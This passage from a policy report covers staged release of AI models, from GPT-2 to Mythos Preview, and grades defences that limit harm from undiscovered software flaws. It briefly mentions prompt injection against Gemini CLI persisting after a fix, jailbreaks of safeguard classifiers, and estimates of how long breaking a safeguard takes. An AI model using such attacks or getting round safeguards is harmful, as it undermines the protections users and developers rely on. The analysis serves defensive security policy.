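It can also be unclear what counts as a fix for a behavioural flaw. After Google corrected Gemini CLI, Tracebit's injection still worked on the model, but the user could see the command. Project Zero will no longer make publication depend on a fix, partly because it often had to exchange several messages with a maker to establish whether a flaw had been fixed. A set publication date would avoid the same dispute over prompt injection, but it would not give the maker a way to remove the flaw.

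### Staged release from GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

An early example of staged release was GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave people time to study the smaller versions, but it did not keep the capability from the public, because two young researchers published their own copy of the full-sized model in August.

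In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. Other limited launches followed, including Mythos 5 in June. OpenAI's Defense Factory service uses its models to find flaws and write fixes for partners, who later withdrew only 0.53% of the fixes. Anthropic also relaxes Claude's safeguards for security professionals it has vetted.

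Partners had a short head start, because the downloadable GLM-5.3 came out four months after they got Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues note that CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 to be about four months behind the leading American models.

A few months of early access can be valuable if defenders use them well. Three software makers that searched their own code with AI shipped many times more fixes than before. Maintainers outside those companies had fixed only about a quarter of Anthropic's reviewed findings by early November, when GLM-5.3 was already available for anyone to download. Early access therefore probably helps most when it goes to the people who can change the code. Lbath and colleagues advise them to start with the code most exposed to attack, though they present this as a deduction, not a tested result.

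Staged release seems less effective at finding flaws in the AI system itself, because partners are few and have little reason to behave like attackers. If a safeguard takes an average of 3,700 hours to break, 20 people at partner companies who each spend two hours a day on it would need about three months. At the same rate, 1,000 members of the public would need about two days. A one-month trial with those partners would have a 28% chance of finding the flaw.

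Partners may also test a different system from the one that is later made public. Mythos Preview's users learned what the model could do, but they could not test Fable 5's new classifier settings, which did not exist yet. Amazon, one of those partners, found its jailbreak only after Fable 5 was public.

Development versions of Chromium are a kind of permanent staged release. In the browser study, Chromium's developers fixed flaws in these versions in 12 days on average, compared with 81 for stable versions. But far fewer outsiders looked at the development versions, with 198 people reporting flaws that affected only those versions and 1,297 reporting flaws in stable ones. In Firefox, flaws in development versions took longer to fix than those in stable versions. An AI company could improve its chances of finding flaws before full release by paying people to attack the restricted version,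 as it already does for public products.

### Limiting the harm from undiscovered flaws

Some measures reduce the harm from a flaw before anyone finds it. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences by the quality of the evidence behind them. A strong grade required a measured security benefit in widely used software, confirmed over several years or by a second organisation. A moderate grade required any measured result on real software. For both grades, the seller could not be the only source. The table shows seven of the defences.

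| Measure | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe programming languages | Strong | Memory flaws fell from 76% of Android platform flaws in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 |
| Smaller attack surface | Moderate | Tailoring an operating system's core to its use removed 50 to 85% of its attack surface |
| Isolating parts of a program from one another | Moderate | After Chrome separated websites, reports of one type of flaw fell from nine to two in six months |
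| Automatic updates | Moderate | Half of the vulnerable machines had the fix in 27 days, against 41 with manual updates |
| Least privilege (giving each program only the access it needs) | Weak | Experts recommend it, but nobody has measured the benefit |
| Isolating systems that no longer get updates | Weak | Governments recommend it, but nobody has measured the benefit |
| Restricting who can use a powerful model | Weak | Companies check identities, with no measured effect on misuse |

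The evidence is strongest for memory-safe languages because they prevent a whole class of flaw. They stop a program from writing outside its own memory, much as parameterised queries stop user input from running as a command. The Android figure is a share of all flaws, so part of the fall could reflect growth in other types. Memory-safe languages do not prevent prompt injection or jailbreaks.

A weak grade means the evidence is poor, not that the measure fails. Least privilege is hard to evaluate because its benefit is the damage it prevents attackers from doing. It may still be the most useful measure on the list for AI agents because, like a sandbox or OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, it does not depend on recognising the attack.

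Automatic updates give attackers less time to use a published fix against people who have not installed it. Automatic updates can also deliver a malicious version faster. The attacker who published a tampered release of Cline depended on people installing it. Lbath and colleagues found no test of any of the 15 measures against attackers who use AI.
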